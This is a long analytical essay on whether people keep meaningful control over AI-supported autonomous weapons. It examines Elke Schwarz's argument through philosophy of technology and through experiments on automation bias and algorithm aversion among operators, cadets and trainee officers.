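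Technology also mediates perception, an idea Verbeek takes from the American philosopher Don Ihde. Some tools, like a blind man's stick, become almost an extension of the body. Others give their user a representation of reality that she has to interpret. The Frailest Thing's *The Ethics of Technological Mediation* quotes Verbeek reporting Ihde's view that such tools always amplify some of what people perceive and reduce the rest. For example, a thermal camera shows a warm body behind a hedge, invisible to the naked eye, but not the colour of the person's clothes. A classifier that draws a box around the body and labels it "person, armed" also draws the operator's attention to the box, and she may not look at the two people outside it.

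Verbeek's main case, analysed in *The Technological Mediation of Morality*, is how ultrasound affects decisions about abortion. Verbeek concludes that the technology helps to constitute people as moral subjects. A scan can reveal a possible disorder before birth, and the parents then face a choice they would not otherwise have had to make. They still make it themselves, but the scan has also changed what they see while deciding.

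### Three claims about influence

These accounts tend not to distinguish between three claims that differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that technology changes what is easy to do. A smartphone makes it easy to answer a message on a train, and ATLAS makes it easy to find a tank in a hedge. Defenders of the instrumental view can accept this claim, since they already hold that tools exist to make tasks easier.

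A stronger claim is that technology changes what its users notice and value. A smartphone owner hears every alert and begins to think slow replies are impolite. An operator who has used targeting software for a month may stop checking the parts of the image that the software leaves unmarked, and may come to regard quick decisions as good ones. This claim contradicts the instrumental view, according to which users bring their own aims and standards to a tool and using it does not change them.

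The strongest claim is that technology determines what people do. On this view, the phone's owner could not have left the message unanswered, and the operator could not have rejected the target. Little in the literature supports this claim about ordinary users. The closest support Schwarz cites is a remark by Michael Dieter and David Gauthier that digital interfaces may habituate users to the point of compulsion, but they write mostly about nudges and habits.

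Schwarz's argument depends on the claim that the software affects what operators notice and value. If the software only made targets easier to find, an operator who knew its weaknesses could use it for what it did well and correct it elsewhere. But to correct it, she has to notice what is wrong and care enough to act. If the software has weakened those habits, she may not correct it, and she may also fail to see that anything has changed. An army that asked its operators whether they felt in control might then get a confident and mistaken answer.

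Schwarz's argument does not depend on the claim that technology determines operators' choices. An army loses control of its weapons if operators too often approve what they should have rejected, even if each of them was free to reject it. The claim would damage Schwarz's case, because it would be odd to warn people against abdicating responsibility if they had no choice.

Some parts of her argument may not depend on rejecting the instrumental view. Of the three limits she describes, only deference to the machine is clearly an influence on the user's habits of mind. Opacity and speed deprive the operator of information and time, and a firm believer in neutral tools could conclude from either limit that the operator has a tool she cannot control. The social power of technology matters less directly here, but it may explain why an armed force would come to accept such a tool, for instance because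 its officers have learned to value speed above deliberation.

### The argument in five steps

Schwarz does not set out her argument in numbered premises, but it can be reconstructed as follows:

1. Meaningful control over a weapon requires people to understand the situation, judge it and act in time.
2. Technology shapes people's capacities to do these things.
3. AI-supported weapons weaken the capacities, because people defer to the machine, cannot see how it reaches its results and have too little time.
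4. Training, design and institutions do not reliably make up for the loss.
5. So nobody can readily assume that people have meaningful control over AI-supported autonomous weapons.

The first step has broad support. It restates conditions that Roff and Moyes, and Horowitz and Scharre, had already proposed, and Schwarz adds Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the decision be the agent's own. Its main difficulty is that it does not specify whose capacities count. If a commander can supply the understanding and judgement before launch, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow, control may remain even when the operator's capacities are weakened. Schwarz would then have to show that technology also weakens the judgement of the commander or the designer. Her account of social power suggests that it could, because planners use the same data and displays as operators, but nearly all of her detailed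 discussion concerns operators.

If Hayles and Verbeek are right about noticing and valuing, the second step follows. It does not by itself show harm, since a capacity can change for the better, so the argument depends mostly on the third step. Schwarz supports that step with psychological research on deference, examples of classifiers that learned the wrong patterns, and defensive weapons that complete their task within seconds. The strength of this support depends on experiments and on particular weapons, and no general theory of technology can settle it.

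Schwarz gives the example of AlphaGo, the program with which Google's DeepMind beat the best human players of the board game Go. AlphaGo made moves that its own programmers could not explain, and Schwarz concludes that people can specify the result such a system should aim at but do not control how it gets there. Gunkel similarly writes of things that people have deliberately designed to exceed their control. AlphaGo shows that a highly capable system can behave in unexplained ways, but whether this amounts to a loss of control depends on what the system may do. AlphaGo's programmers still controlled a good deal, because the program played only legal moves and could affect nothing except the board. A weapon has no comparable limits unless somebody imposes them, and its surprising actions would matter much more.

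### Where the argument is thin

Schwarz says least about the fourth step, although it has to rule out the reply that armies can train people better. In both the 2018 post and the 2021 article, she concedes that training, expertise and long experience might overcome the tendency to defer. In the article, she replies that AI systems depend on frequent updates and fine-tuning, so an operator may never understand the system well enough to catch its failures.

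Software updates pose a real problem, but an armed force could work around it by freezing the software before a deployment, retraining operators after each update, or approving only updates that leave the known weaknesses unchanged. Each measure has drawbacks that an army at war may refuse to accept. Schwarz does not discuss such measures, and her point about updates applies to only one remedy.

On design, she observes that computer scientists are making progress in explaining what their systems do, but argues that the mismatch between human and machine reasoning is partly built into the technology. A system for a complicated, open environment usually has to be more complex, which makes it harder to predict. If that trade-off holds, designers can improve the operator's understanding by accepting a less capable weapon. Whether they will depends on their incentives, and the article's only evidence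 about those is the general military demand for speed.

The 2025 chapter discusses proposed remedies in more detail. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, suggested equipping autonomous weapons with an ethics module that contains the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The philosopher Eric Riesen borrows the idea of tolerance levels from engineering. Somebody sets the limits within which a weapon should work as intended. The regulator or engineer is responsible for failures inside those limits, and the user is responsible for taking the weapon outside them. Riesen accepts that some unforeseen harms will be nobody's fault. Jai Galliott would spread responsibility over everyone involved, from the programmer to the commanding officer, and would replace the sharp line between moral agents and machines with a gradual transition.

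In her chapter for Bächle and Bareis, Schwarz objects that proposals like these turn moral responsibility into a technical function to be allocated among components. She cites the political theorist Hannah Arendt's remark that "where all are guilty, nobody is", and argues that taking responsibility for killing a person differs greatly from taking responsibility for a badly written program. These are serious objections to the proposals of Riesen and Galliott as theories of responsibility, but they are weaker as support for the fourth step. A system of tolerance levels could be a poor account of moral guilt and still keep a weapon out of places where its operators can't control it. To show that it fails at this too, Schwarz would need evidence about how such systems perform.

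Her modest conclusion needs only a modest fourth step. If the first three steps are right, there is a specific reason to doubt that people have control, and anyone who relies on training or design to restore it has to show that it does. Without that evidence, doubt is reasonable even if nobody has proved that training and design fail. The same lack of evidence would not support a claim that control is impossible, since training or design may in fact restore it.

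Schwarz's conclusions have become stronger over time, while the fourth step has gained little support. In the 2021 article she repeats her doubt of 2018, but a few lines later she writes that the conditions for moral agency "cannot be ensured" with autonomous weapons. This could mean that no measure guarantees moral agency every time, which is surely true but would also be true of a rifle, or that no measure will bring about moral agency at all, which the article does not establish. By 2025, she describes the article as having argued that it is "not possible" to exercise moral responsibility viably and meaningfully in an accelerated, AI-enabled chain of attack. The five steps support her doubt, but they would support this later wording only if the fourth step excluded every feasible remedy.

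### Rifles, maps and better sensors

Critics can object that the argument would apply to any tool, since every tool shapes its users. *Technological Mediation and Ethics*, an introduction to Verbeek's approach, extends this idea even to hammers, glasses and fountain pens. A rifle changes what a soldier regards as within reach, and a map draws his attention to roads and away from the people who live beside them. Most soldiers could not explain how the surveyors made the map. If shaping its user meant a tool could not be controlled, nobody would ever have controlled a weapon, and the argument would give no reason to single out AI.

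Schwarz concedes part of this. She writes that technologically advanced armed forces have always placed people inside systems they only partly understand, and that neural networks make this much more pronounced. The difference must therefore be one of degree, and it must come from the third step. A soldier whose map wrongly shows a bridge soon discovers the error. He can compare the map with the ground, he has time to do so, and nobody has told him that the map is better at recognising bridges than he is. An operator with a list of targets may have no independent view of them. This answers the objection only for some weapons, because a crew that can see the marked vehicle through a window is closer to the soldier with the map.

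The contrast also doesn't fully match the division between weapons with AI and weapons without it. Schwarz cites the Phalanx gun and SeaRAM, a missile launcher that defends ships, to show how little time an operator may have, but neither owes its speed to machine learning. Her worry about time therefore applies to many fast automatic weapons, including some that navies have used for decades and seem content with. Either those navies lack meaningful control too, or they secure it before the shooting starts, like the captain who switches on her gun only in a clear sector.

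Some of Schwarz's language could also be criticised as technological determinism, the view that technology drives human behaviour and society while people merely adapt. She writes that when people and AI cooperate, the outcomes are "invariably" skewed towards the machine's decisions, and she compares the human in the system to an executable file. Taken literally, these statements imply that no operator ever overrules the software, so a single case of an operator doing so would refute them.

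Technology can shape what people do without determining it. Latour tried to avoid choosing between technology as neutral and technology as determining, with an approach that became known as actor-network theory. The editors' introduction to his *Where Are the Missing Masses?* explains that the theory treats artefacts as taking part in the negotiations between people and organisations from which technical systems emerge. It does not suppose that machines think or decide as people do. Verbeek likewise regards people as moral agents, though technologically mediated ones, according to the New Books Network's summary of his book *Moralizing Technology* (2011).

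Technology can weaken human control by influencing operators' decisions without determining them. Suppose that operators reject 90 out of every 100 wrong targets when they find the targets themselves, but only 70 when software recommends them. The number of wrong targets that get through triples, from 10 to 30, even though no one has forced the operators to approve anything and they still reject most of the errors. An army could fairly say that its control had weakened without settling whether the operators had free will. These figures are invented, and real ones might show the opposite effect.

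That possibility leads to the most damaging objection, that shaping can strengthen control. Better sensors let a crew see that a house is occupied. A drone that circles for an hour gives its pilot more knowledge of a target than an artillery crew has, and software may flag a nearby school that a tired officer had overlooked. In her post for the ICRC's blog, Schwarz herself allows that technologies might give people new capacities as well as new limitations. If so, the second step of the argument gives no reason to expect a loss of control, and the third must show that the losses outweigh the gains.

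Schwarz could answer that more information does not always give people more control. If a sensor records more than its crew can watch, the crew needs software to sort the recordings and then sees what the software selects. The system as a whole has better information, but the people depend more on the software's selection. This argument is plausible for Project Maven's drone footage, but much less so for a thermal camera that a soldier points at a doorway.

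A second answer comes from technology that makes people behave better. Latour considers a car that will not run unless the driver has fastened her seat belt. A policeman watching her could not tell her from a driver who buckles up out of habit. Latour asks whether the morality is in the current between a switch and a sensor or in the current running down the driver's spine. The car keeps its driver safe and within the law without anyone making a decision at the time. Similarly, a weapon built not to fire at hospitals would be safer, and a lawyer would have good reason to prefer it, but its operator would exercise no more moral judgement than before.

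For someone mainly concerned with wrongful deaths, this is no objection to the weapon. The designers have carried out a human decision to spare hospitals more dependably than a frightened crew might. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could count the refusal as tracking a relevant reason. Schwarz can still insist that hospitals are the easy case, because somebody knew in advance that they mattered, and that operators who are out of practice at judging will do badly in unforeseen situations. The second claim is a prediction about how moral skill changes over time, and if it is false, better sensors and automatic refusals may well leave people with more control than they had.

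### Whose idea of the human

John Williams, a scholar of international relations at Durham University, raises a different problem, which concerns the first step. Almost everyone in the debate asks what makes control meaningful, and Williams (2021) argues in *Locating LAWS* that in doing so they have already assumed who counts as a "meaningful human". He reviews work in security studies, law, ethics and engineering, and finds throughout that supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons assume the same detached, rational individual with rights, modelled on a Western, white and male ideal.

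Williams gives two reasons why this matters. First, the people most likely to live under autonomous weapons, many of them in places where American drones have already flown, have had almost no say in what control should mean. He found no interest in asking them which tasks they would consider suitable for such weapons, or how much military advantage they would trade for more control. Second, the assumed ideal is a weak argument for keeping people in charge. If the best person to control a weapon is calm, unemotional and good at calculating, a machine may be better still, since it does not tire, panic or take revenge.

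Williams points to alternative traditions in which a person does not exist as an isolated individual. In Daoist and Confucian thought, as he describes it, meaning and value lie in the connections between people. Some Andean traditions extend these connections to other living things and the natural world. On these views, a theory of control that starts from one operator's understanding and judgement leaves out most of what makes her a moral agent, including her relation to the people she may kill.

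Part of this criticism applies to Schwarz. Her 2021 standard of moral agency comes largely from Fischer and Ravizza, and it centres on an individual who owns her decisions. This is in some tension with her claim that technology always shapes its users. If she measures operators against someone whose judgement nothing has shaped, she will find a loss of control whatever weapon they use, because no such person has ever existed. She has a partial defence, since even the 2021 article bases morality on a history of human relations. Her later chapter for Bächle and Bareis goes much further towards Williams. There she describes moral agency as always relational and rooted in people's vulnerability to one another, and criticises philosophers who worry about what killing does to the killer while saying little about the dead. On this view, it would matter more to compare operators in different relations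 to their targets than to compare an operator with an ideal.

Williams doesn't argue that existing work on control should be thrown away, or that the debate is an instance of neocolonialism, and he leaves the content of a better standard to research he has not done. He reports that Venezuela, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, and Brazil, Sri Lanka, Cuba and South Africa all framed their positions on autonomous weapons in terms of the laws of war, which is somewhat awkward for his argument. He takes this as a sign of how narrow the permitted language is, but it could equally mean that these governments think the laws of war protect their citizens. Only asking more people would help to decide between the two readings.

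The answers could change the first step of the argument in ways that are hard to predict. Villagers who have lived under drones might, like the ICRC, want strict limits on where a weapon may search and for how long. They might also care more about whether anyone comes to explain a strike afterwards than about whether an operator had ten seconds or sixty to approve it.

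## Whether operators defer to the machine

An operator may have the right information and enough time to use it, and still accept a wrong recommendation because it came from a computer. Psychologists call this automation bias, and Schwarz cites it first when she argues that AI-supported weapons weaken people's capacity to judge. A person who approves each attack adds little human control if the bias is strong and hard to correct. But if it is weak, or if ordinary training removes it, an army has good reason to say that this person is in control.

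### Two types of reasoning

Schwarz takes her explanation from a briefing paper that the roboticist Noel Sharkey wrote for the UN talks in April 2018. Sharkey distinguishes two types of reasoning. Deliberative reasoning draws on more of a person's memory and suits grave or difficult decisions. Automatic reasoning handles routine events. It is much faster, and people use it first because it takes the least effort. Deliberation can override it in a new or exceptional situation, but only if something alerts the person that the situation is exceptional.

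When people reason automatically, they push ambiguity and doubt aside, fit fragments of information into a familiar story, and ignore missing evidence. Suppose that software marks a lorry near the front as hostile, and the operator has seen a dozen enemy supply lorries that week. She takes a vague shape under the tarpaulin for a crate of shells and does not wonder why nobody has seen soldiers near the lorry. She might have reasoned this way without the software, but its recommendation gives her the story before she has looked for herself. Schwarz cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who describes how drone crews similarly interpret ambiguous information within the frame the technology has provided and overlook the gaps.

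Schwarz draws a second reason for deference from Lucy Suchman's research on how people interact with machines. People cannot observe each other's thoughts, so they explain what others do by guessing at their intentions. They treat an opaque machine the same way, and tend to regard it as the expert and themselves as novices. An operator who does not know why the software marked the lorry may therefore assume it had a good reason.

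Psychologists disagree about whether the mind divides so neatly into two systems. Critics argue that speed, lack of effort and lack of awareness do not reliably occur together, so a process can be fast but conscious, or slow and still biased. Fast judgement is also not always bad. Schwarz herself draws on the defence researchers Richard Breton and Éloi Bossé, who argue that people can intervene in an automated process only if the situation matches a mental model in their long-term memory. An experienced operator may make that match instantly, and on this account doing so helps her catch the machine's mistake.

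Schwarz's argument does not depend on the two-systems theory. It requires only that people accept wrong recommendations more often than they should, whatever the mental process behind it, and experiments can test that directly.

### Errors of commission and omission

The term "automation bias" comes from work by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the 1990s. They described people who use a machine's output as a "heuristic replacement" for seeking and thinking about information. Researchers still cite their 1999 article with Mark Burdick, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, as a source of the concept. In 2004 the engineer Mary Cummings applied the concept to decision-support systems for urgent tasks. According to Schwarz, Cummings thought the bias might be harmless in mundane and repetitive work but dangerous in lethal decisions, where operators may lose track of the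 situation and fail to override the system.

An operator makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice from the machine, for example by approving an attack on a tractor that the software has listed as a tank. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no alert. This happens if the software correctly lists a tank but puts no box around the school bus behind it, and she doesn't notice the bus. She can at least doubt the tractor's label on the screen, but nothing prompts her to look for the bus.

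Schwarz discusses a fatal 2016 Tesla crash that shows how omission works. The car's software failed to recognise the white side of a lorry trailer against a bright sky. The driver had been relying on the car and was distracted, so he did not brake either.

Errors of omission are particularly relevant to autonomous weapons because a supervisor who can only veto attacks has to notice that something is wrong when the system reports no problem. An operator who approves recommendations mainly risks an error of commission, which means following a wrong recommendation. The recent experiments on military tasks measure almost only errors of commission, so they provide little direct evidence about supervisors who can only veto.

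### Random advice about whom to kill

The highest rates of deference come from Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. They asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 people online to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, eight images flashed for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, after which the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children but did not tell them that the robot's advice was random.

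When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. When it agreed, they almost never changed their minds. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent for first answers to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. Online, it fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent. Participants changed their firing decisions about as often as their identifications, even though the robot had introduced itself as fallible.

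Laboratory participants still used some judgement of their own, however. Those who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way. Participants were also more likely to give way when their first answer was wrong. If they had reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers regardless of whether these were right, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 per cent, so they were still making some use of what they had seen.

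It is also unclear how unreasonable the participants were. Suppose a person who is right 72 per cent of the time disagrees with an adviser about a yes-or-no question. If the adviser is right equally often and their errors are independent, each is equally likely to be right. If the adviser is better, the person should switch. Participants received no feedback on their own accuracy or the robot's, and the online group rated the robot as more capable than themselves, at 3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale. Switching made sense given that belief, and their mistake was to believe that an unknown machine was good at the task.

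Holbrook and colleagues provide good evidence that people credit machines with competence the machines have not demonstrated. Their results are weaker evidence that operators ignore what they can see, because the symbol had disappeared by the time participants had to decide. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison, and the researchers say they did not intend the task to model how armed forces identify targets.

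### Cadets and civilians

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a larger experiment comparing advice from an AI with advice from a person. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was right.

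Deference varied with how much people knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the strongest background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to become confident but not enough to see their mistakes. The result for the strongest group calls for some caution, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the factual quiz questions about AI correctly. A "strong background" therefore mostly meant having heard about AI, used it or done some programming.

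*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on future officers. It compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who did the aircraft task in May 2025, with the 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, civilians switched to its wrong answer an estimated 18.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 15 to 21.3) and cadets 8.3 per cent (4.4 to 12.1), after adjustment for other differences between the groups. The intervals do not overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

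These rates probably understate how often wrong advice misled people who had started with the right answer. They appear to include every easy round with wrong AI advice, even those in which the participant's first answer was already wrong and the advice could not mislead them.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had more experience with AI and did better in the practice rounds, getting 77 per cent correct compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. But neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice once the researchers took the others into account. The cadets also all attended West Point, an American academy that selects its students, while the civilians came from nine countries. The researchers had surveyed the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became widely known. Any of these differences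 could explain part of the gap.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Neither group followed the AI significantly more than the human analyst.

People who follow an analyst as readily as an algorithm may simply be taking advice, as members of any large organisation must, rather than showing a bias towards machines. Deferring to a program can still have different consequences for control, because a program can issue thousands of recommendations while an analyst writes a few, and one flaw in the program may affect all of its recommendations. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the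 Iraq war. With so few people, far fewer independently examine each target.

### Labels that changed nothing

Australian researchers found no measurable deference. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner 500 metres from a checkpoint, protecting colleagues on foot. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared who turned out to be holding a rifle or a camera, or a handgun or a phone. Some clips carried a text label like those image-recognition software produces, and others had none. The labels could be right or wrong. The trainee had to decide whether to shoot.

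Labels made no significant difference to whether trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for anyone to need help, so they blurred it and tested a second group, but the labels still had no significant effect. In the blurred clips with the rifle and the camera, trainees were right 72.2 per cent of the time with wrong labels and 69.4 per cent with correct ones. Many said they had stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake.

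The second group had only 27 members, who together made about 54 decisions for each kind of label in each set of clips, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. Trainees also reported that the labels had harmed their decisions in 45.2 per cent of the blurred clips with wrong labels, which suggests that they did not simply ignore them. Some found the clips slow and lacking in urgency.

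The Australian trainees could watch the man and his rifle and mostly relied on what they saw, whereas Holbrook's participants in the American robot experiment had only a fading memory of a symbol and mostly deferred to the robot. The experiments differ in too many respects to isolate the cause, but the pattern suggests that people defer most when they have little evidence of their own. If so, an operator with a bare list of targets would be more likely to defer than a crew that can see the marked vehicle.

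### What students and volunteers cannot show

Participants in these experiments made decisions with no lives at stake, and none had been awake for 30 hours or had a commander waiting for an answer. Fear and fatigue might make operators rely on the software more, and might also make them stick rigidly to their first impression.

The unrealistic pattern of errors in the robot and aircraft experiments may matter more. Their advice was wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly field software that bad. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Three months of correct advice may therefore produce more deference than a 12-minute survey can detect.

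Participants in both experiments had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing a list of targets usually sees the machine's answer first, so she has no judgement of her own to defend. This too suggests that the experiments underestimate deference in practice, although nobody has measured by how much.

Cadets are closer to the relevant population than online volunteers, but most have never operated such a system in war. A sergeant with 15 years' service may rely on his own judgment more than a cadet does, or he may defer more because a machine has saved his life. Kahn and colleagues call for experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

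### A thousand recommendations

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. An attentive reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong targets and 5 per cent of the right ones. She approves 70 wrong targets and 855 right ones, so 7.6 per cent of the targets she approves are wrong. A deferential reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the wrong targets and 1 per cent of the right ones. He approves 95 wrong targets and 891 right ones, so 9.6 per cent of the targets he approves are wrong. Without any review, the figure would be 10 per cent.

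The deferential reviewer has rejected 14 recommendations, and his commander could cite each as proof that a human is in control, but only five of those rejections prevented a wrongful attack. The attentive reviewer has prevented 30 wrongful attacks but let through the other 70 errors. For only 5 per cent of approved targets to be wrong, she would have to catch 55 of the 100 errors while still rejecting 5 per cent of the right targets.

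A review multiplies the odds that a target is wrong by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer approves and *b* is the share of right ones. Before review, the odds are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. The ratio *a*/*b* is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, for the attentive reviewer and 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, for the deferential one. If a reviewer approves right and wrong targets at the same rate, the ratio is 1 and her review leaves the odds unchanged, however many recommendations she rejects.

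Better software can hide poor review. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the deferential reviewer lets 19 through, far fewer than the 70 his attentive colleague missed with the worse software. An army that cares about results may prefer this combination, and people near the front might too. But the software then provides nearly all of the safety. If the enemy changes its vehicles and the number of errors rises to 300, the deferential reviewer will approve 285 of them. Human review matters most when the software is worse than anyone expected, and a reviewer who is used to agreeing with it is poorly prepared to notice the problem.

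### The Patriot and the Vincennes

In two accidents in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated functions that track aircraft and identify them as friend or foe. An error in a decision aid started a series of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made matters worse.

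The Patriot is a standard example of automation bias, but the default settings suggest that the crews' psychology was only part of the problem, because their organisation had arranged for the machine's answer to stand unless somebody objected. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers rather than a biased operator. They make a similar argument about Lavender, the Israeli database that ranks people as possible targets. On their reading of later press reports, early claims that reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training the reviewers to be more sceptical would have changed little.

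In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification in favour of their own wrong judgement. This account may overstate how deliberately the crew distrusted the system, since frightened people can also misread a correct display. In either case, more deference to the machine might have saved the passengers.

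Sharkey's account of automatic reasoning fits both disasters. A crew that expects an attack will read fragments of information as signs of one and overlook whatever contradicts it. The account therefore implies that people under pressure will favour whichever explanation they adopt first, whether or not it came from a machine. If the software provides that explanation, they will tend to agree with it, but if they already have one, they may dismiss a correct reading on the screen.

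These two cases show that a general instruction to trust the system less would be poor advice. It might have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the crew of the Vincennes another reason to ignore the correct identification. Two cases cannot show whether operators more often trust the system too much or too little.

### When people distrust algorithms

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even with evidence that the machine is more reliable. The Australian trainees who gave up on the labels after one mistake showed this tendency, and the civilians in the nine-country survey who knew least about AI showed a milder form.

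Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than automation bias, at about 45 per cent of trials among civilians and 44 per cent among cadets. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected good advice, which makes them weaker evidence against Schwarz than they appear. The researchers seem to have counted every trial in which a participant received correct advice from the AI and did not switch, including those in which the participant had already given the right answer. The civilian figure is based on 1,592 trials, close to the roughly 1,580 expected if 702 people each played five easy rounds and received AI advice in 45 per cent of them. The researchers also acknowledge that people may keep an answer out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

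Distrust of algorithms refutes the strongest version of Schwarz's claim, that outcomes are "invariably" skewed towards the machine's decision. Even in the robot experiment, participants did not give way to the robot in about 33 per cent of disagreements online and 42 per cent in the laboratory. But distrust does not restore control. Suppose that a suspicious reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the 100 wrong recommendations and 40 per cent of the 900 right ones. She approves 40 wrong targets and 540 right ones, so 6.9 per cent of her approvals are wrong, only slightly better than the attentive reviewer's 7.6 per cent. She stops 30 more wrongful attacks than the attentive reviewer, but also 315 more justified ones.

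Someone who cares only about wrongful deaths may think that trade-off is worthwhile. The reviewer's commander, whose own troops may be under fire from some of those 315 targets, will probably want to replace her or switch to automatic approval. Both need a reviewer who can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and neither a trusting nor a suspicious temperament provides that ability.

### Training, screens and delay

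Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use and over-rely on it, not in the technology itself. If that is right, armed forces can reduce the danger by changing how people work. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine Tesla's Autopilot, accidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy. They likewise argue that organisations can mitigate automation bias through training, design and better processes.

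The main evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets. They made errors of commission less than half as often as the civilians did, and they paid attention to how well an adviser had been tested. Deference is therefore probably not a fixed feature of human psychology. However, the researchers did not train one group of cadets and leave another untrained, so the experiment cannot show how much training contributed or which part of it worked. It also cannot show whether the advantage would last through months of work with software that is nearly always right.

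One plausible exercise is to let operators see the software fail. The Australian trainees saw it fail by accident, and they said this made them distrust correct labels too. Training would have to teach operators when the software fails, for instance that it confuses tractors with tanks at dusk, so that they become suspicious only in those conditions. Schwarz's objection about software updates applies here, since a new version may fail in different conditions.

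Design can help if it makes people check for themselves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs encourage users to question a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust. A targeting screen could, for example, show the image without a label and ask the operator what she sees before revealing the software's answer. Participants in the robot experiment also gave their own answer first, but most reversed it when the robot disagreed. Answering first gives an operator a judgement to compare with the machine's, but she needs good evidence for it if she is to keep it when the machine disagrees.

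Making the machine seem less human would do less to reduce deference. Online participants reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that displayed its verdicts as text.

The simplest remedy is a forced delay. The software could, for example, lock the "accept" button for 30 seconds. None of these experiments isolated the effect of a delay. The Australian researchers suspected that trainees depended less on the labels because the clips were unhurried, which supports adding one. But Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked and still deferred to random advice, because the image no longer contained the symbol they needed. A delay will help an operator who can use another camera or call a patrol, but one who can only keep looking at the same labelled box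 will probably make the same decision.

These remedies are designed for someone who approves recommendations. They do less for a supervisor who watches an autonomous weapon and must notice the one attack she should stop. A locked button cannot prevent an error of omission, because her mistake is not pressing anything. An armed force could test her by inserting false targets into exercises without warning and counting how many attacks she aborts. It would have to repeat the test after months of uneventful duty, when she has the most reason to expect the machine to be right.

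## Whether operators can know enough

A delay before the "accept" button unlocks helps an operator only if she can use the time to learn something about the target. The information she needs depends on how the software might be wrong. Its data may omit a crucial fact, such as that the man on the screen wants to surrender. It may have reached its answer for a bad reason that she cannot see. Or it may have worked well in trials but be failing now because conditions are different. Schwarz's complaint that people cannot see how the system reaches its results mostly concerns hidden reasons, but missing facts and changed conditions may do more harm.

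### Facts that sensors do not record

Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular object it will hit. As the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021) explains, the weapon is triggered when something in its surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised approximation of a type of target. A profile can include only what sensors measure or databases hold, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal.

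Warships are fairly easy to identify because few other things at sea look like them. Combatants are harder to identify because "combatant" is a legal and social status that depends on whether someone belongs to an armed force. Civilians also lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. Cameras can't record membership, so software can only detect things that tend to go with it, such as a rifle, a uniform or frequent calls to a suspect's phone. Civilians can show some of the same signs, since a farmer may own a rifle and a fighter's brother may call him every evening.

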